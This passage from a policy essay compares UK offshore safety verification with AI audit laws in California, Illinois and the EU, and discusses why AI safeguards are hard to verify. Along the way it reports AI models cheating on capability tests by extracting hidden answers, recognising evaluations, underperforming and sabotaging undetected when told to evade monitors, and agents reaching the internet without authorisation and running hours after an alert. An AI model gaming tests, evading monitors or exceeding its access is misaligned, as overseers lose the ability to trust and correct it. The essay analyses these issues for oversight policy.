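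This threshold is higher than the one HSE applies offshore, where an inspector can prohibit work that risks serious personal injury. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the sandbox still had a route to the internet, but a regulator who knew this might have lacked compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. To deal with an ordinary safeguard failure, the state would need a milder power, such as an order to stop one kind of test until an IVO had checked the repair.

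Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their own models. Newsom's order asked whether an IVO could verify such a "kill switch" on an ongoing basis. The switch would be the AI safeguard most like a riser valve, because each performs one function and a verifier can time it. The standard would have to define shutdown, since stopping new requests may leave existing agents running. OpenAI's agents were still active nearly five hours after the July alert, longer than any useful time limit would allow.

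The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If the reporting period had started with the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's deadline would have been 3 August under the current limit and 21 July under the proposed one, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway. Widening the definition of an incident might matter more. In his order, Newsom asked for a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer, which implies that the current one may not. A 48-hour deadline would not have helped in May if the agents' first unauthorised internet access did not count as an incident.

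Reports under California's SB 53 go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from its public records law, according to the text of the act, so developers can give officials sensitive details without making them public. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from a developer that does not comply.

Some of the proposals go beyond verification. They would let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research. An IVO could check those figures against data-centre records, as the January audit plan proposes for its higher levels.

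### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them every year. California has so far only proposed making audits compulsory. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Illinois law also sets rules for accessing and publishing the results and for how long to keep them. The coalition campaigns for AI legislation, and its staff offered input on the wording of the Illinois bill.

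The audits will probably concentrate on each developer's safety framework, which the act requires it to publish, follow and update every year. The framework must cover how the developer assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, as well as its cybersecurity and internal governance. Developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model.

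A developer in Illinois can therefore no longer decline an audit, as it still can in California. But the developer still writes the framework that the auditor will use, so a vague promise in it would leave the auditor little to test. A yearly audit may also be too infrequent to catch a problem that develops as fast as OpenAI's did.

The two states' laws complement each other because Illinois creates demand for audits and California, where most of the developers are, regulates who may supply them. Transparency Coalition reports that Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

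### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules on general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act does not itself require an outside evaluator.

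The requirement for outside evaluation comes from the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign and must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to evaluate a model themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it too. The outside evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate security. The developer chooses them and must give them enough access, information and time.

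One of two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is at least about as safe as a suitable earlier model. This is sensible for small updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself, and a mistake could go unnoticed because no outside evaluator would check the model.

The other exception applies when the developer has searched early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. There are so few specialised evaluators that a developer might use this exception in good faith, especially if several companies release models in the same month. A developer that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code doesn't say how much to allow, so responses could range from adding a paragraph to the report to delaying the release.

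A developer that uses either exception must justify doing so in the model report it sends to the AI Office. If outsiders evaluated the model, the developer includes their available reports, subject to confidentiality. The public gets a summarised version where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

For testing after release, the code's signatories also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to take legal action against evaluators who follow reasonable rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 working days. On publication, the code is better than Anthropic's October terms for its lowest tier, which require evaluators to get the company's approval.

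Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators' access may include source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

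The Commission's power to appoint experts is the closest current law comes to providing an evaluator that the developer didn't choose. But this power is for investigations and does not provide for regular visits. The Commission has to decide that a particular model needs attention, which is hard if the only warning signs are inside the company.

### How the laws compare with the offshore rules

The table puts the same questions to each scheme. The column for California's proposals assumes that the legislature adopts them as published.

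| | UK offshore | California, enacted | California, proposed | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the safeguards? | Duty holder, with the verifier's comments | Developer, in its framework | Developer, though the state would require a shutdown mechanism | Developer, in its framework | Developer, in its framework and model report |
| Who sets the standard? | Duty holder, with the verifier's comments | Mainly the developer | State | Mainly the developer | Developer, within the code's terms |
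| Who appoints the verifier? | Duty holder | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, or possibly the state | Developer | Developer; the Commission can add experts |
| Who receives the findings? | Duty holder; HSE can inspect them | Developer | State regulators | Set by the act's access and publication rules | AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |
| Who can stop operation? | HSE | Nobody, under these laws | State, in an emergency | No such power reported | Commission, for the EU market |

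The largest gap, shown in the first row, is that none of the AI schemes clearly requires a developer to list its critical safeguards and invite the verifier to object to the list. A safety framework is a weak substitute because it describes a company's general approach. For example, OpenAI could have published an accurate framework without mentioning its package service.

The laws also lack the offshore rule on reservations. An auditor in California can recommend a remedy, but the company does not have to record why if it rejects the recommendation. Legislators could add this duty easily, since it requires no new tests and no agreement on how safe a model should be.

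When HSE prohibits work on an installation, the dangerous activity stops. The Commission can withdraw a model from the EU market, but the model that led the July attack was never meant for sale, so a ban on selling it would not have stopped the evaluation. California's proposed standards would apply during training and development, so they suit accidents of this kind better.

### The American offshore regulator's reversal

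The United States once planned to license offshore verifiers, much as California now proposes to license AI auditors. In April 2016 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the American offshore regulator, issued a well control rule in response to the Macondo blowout. Operators would have to use a BSEE-approved verification organisation for some checks on blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that seal a well in an emergency, such as whether the device could cut through the drill pipe.

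The duty was to begin a year after BSEE published a list of approved organisations. Until then, operators could use other independent third parties. BSEE had still not published the list in May 2019, when it issued a revised rule that dropped the approval requirement. Operators still had to obtain independent checks, but they could keep using a classification society, a licensed engineering firm or a registered professional engineer. BSEE expected that most of the approved organisations would be firms already doing this work, so it thought approving them would add cost and improve safety little.

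The approval system never started, so we cannot tell from its removal whether approved verifiers would have found more faults. BSEE's argument could apply to AI, however. California's first IVOs would probably be the organisations that developers already invite, and a licence would not make them better at testing models. A licence would be useful mainly because the state could revoke it if an auditor softened its reports.

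The reversal also shows that a duty can easily lapse if it depends on a regulator's list. AB 1405 carries the opposite risk, because its ban on unregistered audits starts in January 2029 even if the registry is not working well, and a slow agency could leave developers with too few registered auditors. If California makes audits compulsory, it should probably let existing evaluators continue under temporary registration until the agency has processed their applications.

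### Objections about cost, liability and competence

Overlapping compulsory audits add to a developer's costs. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit in which the auditor gathers most of its own evidence would cost $1 million or more. Since $1 million is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year, the fee is a poor reason to exempt the largest companies, though a much better one to exempt a small firm whose models pose little risk.

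A developer that prepared separate audits for Illinois, California and the EU could occupy three teams of scarce specialists with much the same work. SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing audits that satisfy its requirements. A Mondaq article suggests that companies may also be able to reuse work done under general standards such as ISO 42001 and SOC 2, though they would have to check for gaps. Reusing audits would save money, but an audit of management procedures should not replace a test of a filter or sandbox.

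The November report recommends that California fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors. At a rate of 10%, the surcharge would add $100,000 to the price of a $1 million audit but only $30,000 to that of a cursory $300,000 audit. A levy on revenue would raise money without giving developers a reason to choose the cheaper audit.

The dispute over liability has already changed SB 813. One version in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have had private bodies certify models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Scholl made the same objection to the proposal by Fathom, which sponsored the bill, according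 to the California State Assembly.

The enacted law has no such presumption. Under it, an audit carried out under a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Supporters can reasonably reply that a voluntary scheme needs to offer developers an incentive, but that argument would no longer apply if audits became compulsory.

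The wording has a weakness because it refers only to whether an audit took place, not to what the developer did afterwards. A company might commission a thorough audit, ignore its main finding and still cite the audit in court, though the victim's lawyers could try to obtain the report and use it against the company. The offshore defence is stricter, because hiring a verifier would not by itself prove that the duty holder took all reasonable precautions.

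Others, including Dean Ball, doubt that policymakers can design good standards yet. The failures of Britain's old certification regime give this concern some support. California may also depend on AI companies' engineers for advice on the criteria, which would give those companies influence over who can audit them.

A regulator with less expertise than the developers can still check whether an auditor had the access it asked for, whether a company answered each finding, and whether a safeguard met a stated limit. Setting the limit is harder, so California could start with requirements that are easy to measure, such as the time needed to shut down a model or the share of agent runs without a monitor. It could add limits on miss rates for misuse filters once evaluators agree on how to measure them.

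California's legal authority to halt a model is also uncertain. Developers serve customers across the country and abroad, so a state order could cut off users in every other state. A developer might challenge such an order in court, and Congress could replace the state's rules with national ones. In his order, Newsom says that California is acting because federal action is not forthcoming, but a court would still have to decide how far the state's power extends.

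## Where the offshore comparison fails

A law can give a verifier access and let a regulator stop work, but the verifier must still be able to tell whether a safeguard works. AI safeguards differ from offshore equipment in six ways that make this harder.

### Wear and attack

The reliability figure for a riser valve depends on dangerous faults developing at a steady rate, so that regular testing keeps the risk low. Attackers, unlike corrosion, change their approach after a fix, and an AI safety filter's failure rate can jump from almost nothing to nearly 100% on the day somebody publishes a way around it.

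Offshore safety cases were not designed for opponents like those who attack an AI system's misuse filter. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm its surroundings do to it. A misuse filter involves both, because an attack on the filter can harm the public.

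The nuclear industry defines a design basis threat, the worst attack that a plant must be able to withstand. A developer could do the same for a filter, for example by specifying an attack by ten skilled people with three months and $100,000 of computing power. The verifier would then report whether the filter withstood that attack.

This would mean measuring robustness in effort instead of time. In tests of Anthropic's latest classifiers, red-teamers made one high-risk finding in an estimated 1,736 hours. If such findings occur at random, the 95% upper confidence limit on the average number in that period is 4.74, or one every 366 hours. The tests therefore support a claim that similar red-teamers need at least 366 hours per finding on average. A verifier could check compliance with a standard written that way, though a team of ten would work that many hours in about a week.

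OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes two kinds of jailbreak test. Regression tests repeat attacks that worked in earlier test periods, and automated red-teaming looks for new ones. A regression test is much like a valve test, since a verifier can easily repeat it and get a clear result. Automated red-teaming is more informative, but its results go out of date as attackers get better tools. Someone would therefore have to keep raising the design basis threat, which is the level of attack the safeguards must withstand.

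### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a valve, which closes the same way whether or not a verifier is watching, a language model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Models can often tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best in its family. Needham and colleagues (2025) had reported scores up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 when the transcripts showed a model working as an agent.

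These scores measure what models can recognize when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations in their study came from public sources and may not resemble a given company's traffic.

Models sometimes mention, without being asked, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such comments rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. A low rate is not very reassuring either, because a model may recognise a test and not mention it. According to an Anthropic report quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Opus 4.6 commented on tests less than its predecessor, but other analysis suggested it could often tell them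 from real use anyway. Krywko quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt on a similar change. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they recognised who was talking to them, but in newer models this is "no longer visible".

Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside it for signs that it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this with six models that anyone can download. They used pairs of prompts that mentioned either a real user or an evaluator to find a pattern of internal activity that separated evaluations from ordinary chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would show it. The signal may partly reflect style, because benchmark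 questions don't read much like ordinary chats. But a verifier who read only the answers would have little evidence of whether a model recognized the test.

The best reply is that a model may recognise a test and behave no differently, and there is some evidence for this. Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing comments about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another team's finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

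Other results point the opposite way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness inside Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases misbehaved more in scenarios designed to tempt it. The small effects that Knecht and colleagues found are less reassuring than they seem, because they concern what models write about being tested. Work by Heidari and colleagues suggests that this is a poor guide to what models recognise. The effect of test awareness on behaviour probably varies between models, so a verifier can't assume that it is absent.

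A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system misbehaves in a proportion *m* of cases when it takes a situation to be real, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *a* of the tests. Only the remaining tests can reveal anything, so the usual 3/*n* limit after *n* clean trials becomes:

$$m \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-a)}$$

If the system recognises 90% of the tests, 1,000 clean trials support a limit of 3% instead of 0.3%. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials supports any limit. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the share of tests a system recognises, and an AUROC score does not measure it. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested. That seems to have been the right decision, much as an offshore verifier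 should record that it could not witness a test.

### What the cheating did to METR's measurement

Models can also distort a test of their abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is roughly how long a person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

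| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. A performance standard that depends on a model's abilities would need to specify in advance how to score cheating, since that choice changed the result more than twentyfold here.

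METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. Offshore, a fall in verifiers' findings is also ambiguous, but the equipment can't learn from earlier inspections.

One response is to watch models in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt objected that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and dangerous situations may also be too rare in ordinary use to show up in a sample.

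Another is to rely less on tests. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases that infer safety mainly from a developer's failure to find problems just before release. Engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. An AI verifier could likewise examine development decisions. For example, OpenAI avoids penalising models for what they write in their chain of thought, because that might teach them to hide their intentions. Training records could show whether the company had kept to that policy, even if the model could recognise tests. This would not establish that the model was trustworthy, so its dispositions (what it tends to do when free to choose) would still be largely unverified.

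### Barriers that share a fault

If two offshore barriers fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities. In general, the chance that both a model and its monitor fail is:

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{violation}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{violation})$$

A monitor can score well on staged violations and still miss many real ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of risky tasks, and its monitor misses 5% of staged violations. If the monitor does equally well on real violations, one goes unnoticed in 0.05% of risky tasks, or one in 2,000. But the monitor is usually a language model too, and similar training may have left both with the same blind spots. If it misses half of the model's real violations, the rate rises to one in 200.

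Bloomfield and Rushby write that diverse components almost certainly increase reliability, but that it is very hard to say by how much. A monitor from a different developer may help less than one would hope. Li and colleagues had six models from three developers judge one another's transcripts, all from real use. Every judge rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, so the judges shared a bias despite coming from different developers. Spotting violations is a different task, but there is no obvious reason to expect monitors to be free of shared biases.

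A monitor that reads the chain of thought also depends on the model it watches, because that model writes the text. OpenAI reported in September that Astra's monitorability had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. The model's system card, OpenAI's detailed report on its tests, calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

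These results come largely from tests in which people told Astra to evade the monitors, so they don't show that it does so without being told to. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That is good news if the flagging system was equally good at catching misbehaviour in both models. If it relied on the chain of thought, some of the difference could come from missed violations, and OpenAI's short summary leaves this unclear.

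The trend may continue. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent set by its looped transformer design, which reuses the same network layers repeatedly. They feared that other developers would take the technique further, until humans could no longer follow their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Such a standard would give verifiers something to check, and might make developers count the loss of monitoring as a drawback of a new design.

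For some hazards, a developer can avoid the problem with a much simpler barrier. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, separate components that keep a system within safe limits regardless of how it works internally. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, relies on a few measurements such as temperature and pressure. A network guard could block every outside connection from a sandbox and record each attempt, whatever the agent had written in its chain of thought. A guard like this has its own faults, as OpenAI's misconfiguration in September showed, but they don't come from the model's training.

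Simple guards work only when safe actions differ from dangerous ones in some simple way. A guard that blocks forbidden connections won't stop an agent from putting a subtle flaw into a program, and only a reader who understands the code would notice the flaw. Another model will probably have to do most of that reading. The verifier should then assume that this monitor shares some faults with the model it watches, and ask for results from testing the monitor on violations the watched model has actually committed.

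### Models that change within weeks

An offshore installation may operate for decades, and the duty holder must review its safety case thoroughly at least every five years. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared on 24 July, eight weeks after the one for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. At that rate, Anthropic would release about 32 generations of the model in five years. METR's eleven-week study of research at Anthropic took longer than the interval between those two models.

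Evaluators can save time by starting from the previous assessment. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged it a small improvement on GPT-5, with no changes to its architecture, training incentives or means of acting that mattered for the risks in question, and extended its earlier conclusion. This is sensible, and similar to setting conditions under which an audit conclusion expires, but it works only when there have been no such changes. Astra had a new architecture and was harder to monitor, so an evaluator could not simply extend a conclusion about Sol's monitors.

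A long series of comparisons can hide a gradual change. If nobody objects to each new model being 10% riskier than the last, the risk roughly doubles after seven releases, or in just over a year at eight-week intervals. An error in one assessment can also carry over to the next. In its July system card, Anthropic based part of its favourable assessment of Opus 5 on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. In September, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty because of incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. If that doubt applies to Fable 5, it also weakens the conclusion about Opus 5. To limit both problems, a verifier could compare each new model with a fixed earlier one as well as its immediate predecessor, and repeat the full assessment after a set number of releases.

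Many safeguards don't change with every model. A developer may keep the same sandbox, logging system and shutdown procedure through several releases, so a verifier can check them on a regular schedule. Rapid development is a much greater problem for conclusions about the model itself, which may be out of date before the verifier finishes writing them.

### Disputed hazards

Offshore engineers broadly know what they are trying to prevent and can work from tested codes for fires, explosions and blowouts, whereas AI developers and their critics still disagree about which harms to count.

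Experience in aviation suggests that this gap is serious. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the accidents involving modern aircraft came from safety requirements that did not cover all the hazards, and none resulted from a failure to verify that the systems met those requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor. An AI system could likewise pass a careful check against requirements that omit a serious hazard.

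The two assurance papers find this weakness in current AI practice. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit focus on malicious users of very advanced systems and neglect the damage that merely adequate AI could do on a vast scale. Feakins and colleagues show that even researchers who focus on catastrophes use different thresholds. One influential paper counts harms that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while another includes a model's ability to help make weapons. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a goal that a model has learned wrongly becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides.

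Severity is also hard to handle because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, the calculated risk could appear infinite if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until further measures would cost grossly more than their benefits are worth. This principle helps only if someone can put a finite value on the harm, since otherwise no precaution would be too expensive.

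People who disagree about hazards can still agree on some safeguards. A network boundary helps against theft, escape and accidents like the one at Hugging Face, so it belongs on the critical list regardless of which hazard worries people most. Offshore hazard analysis was also incomplete at first, as the early fatigue failures in the North Sea showed.

For the remaining disagreements, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unsafe. A verifier could write one about a hazard the developer had left out and require a written answer. This would extend the offshore reservation from the equipment list to the hazard analysis. Without such a challenge, the safety case could become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document used to approve decisions the company has already made. But a verifier can't decide how much risk the public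 should bear. Offshore, Parliament and the regulator had largely decided that before verification began.

### Weights that cannot be recalled

When HSE stops work on an installation, the installation stays where it is. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also switch it off. But once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator can reliably recover every copy.

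Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the safeguards in this comparison. A user who runs the model on private computers can leave out the filters and monitors, and the developer can't restrict access or shut the model down. The user can also change the model. Heidari and colleagues made models mention evaluations more often by adjusting their internal activity, and they needed only the published weights from the developers.

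Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking, before deploying a system, how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether recovery would be possible. By that test, publishing a model's weights needs much stronger evidence than offering the same model through the company's own service. A developer could offer the service first, learn from several months of attacks, and then decide whether to publish. Stealing the weights has the same consequences as publishing them, so protection against theft must meet an equally high standard, even at companies that never release weights.

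Before a model is published, a verifier can still usefully test whether it could cause serious harm without safeguards, including after hostile retraining. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the kind of argument that would be most convincing. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, and that fact is much stronger evidence than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. The AI equivalent would be a model that had never learned the dangerous material. Feakins and colleagues doubt that developers can remove all such material from training data at its present scale, and someone could teach it to the model later. The verifier's conclusion would therefore be less certain than the one about the reactor, and nobody could withdraw the model if the conclusion proved wrong.

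### Which safeguards fit the comparison

The six differences affect some safeguards more than others. The table ranks safeguards at a developer that keeps its weights private, from the best fit with offshore verification to the worst. The order is a matter of judgement.

| Safeguard | Fit | What a verifier can establish | What could undermine the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown procedure | Very good | How long it takes to stop every running copy in an unannounced drill | Copies outside the company's control |
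| Access controls and network isolation | Good | Whether the settings are correct and withstand a specified attack | Unknown software flaws |
| Logging | Good | Whether logs match independent records of activity | Agents that can alter the logs |
| Misuse filters | Fair | The miss rate, or the effort a specified attacker needs | New methods of attack |
| Monitors that read the chain of thought | Poor to fair | The miss rate on known violations | Shared blind spots and less readable reasoning |
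| The model's own dispositions | Poor | How the model behaved in the tests | Recognition of the tests |

The safeguards at the top have a definite function, and a verifier can test them without trusting the model. Much of the trouble at OpenAI in July occurred in these safeguards, so offshore methods would suit most of those failures fairly well.

But AI developers rely heavily on the safeguard at the bottom. OpenAI, for example, calls alignment its "primary lever" against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. Bloomfield and Rushby would reverse this emphasis. They compare relying on adjustments to the model itself to "the fox guarding the henhouse", and argue that if engineers can't provide strong assurance for one component, they should design the system so that another compensates for it.

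The model's purpose limits how far a developer can follow that advice. OpenAI barred frontier training from the live internet in October, so a verifier can check the barrier and worry less about what the model would do without it. But customers buy agents to send emails, change files and use websites. A barrier that stopped those actions would make the product useless, so the developer has to allow them and rely partly on dispositions that no outsider can yet verify.
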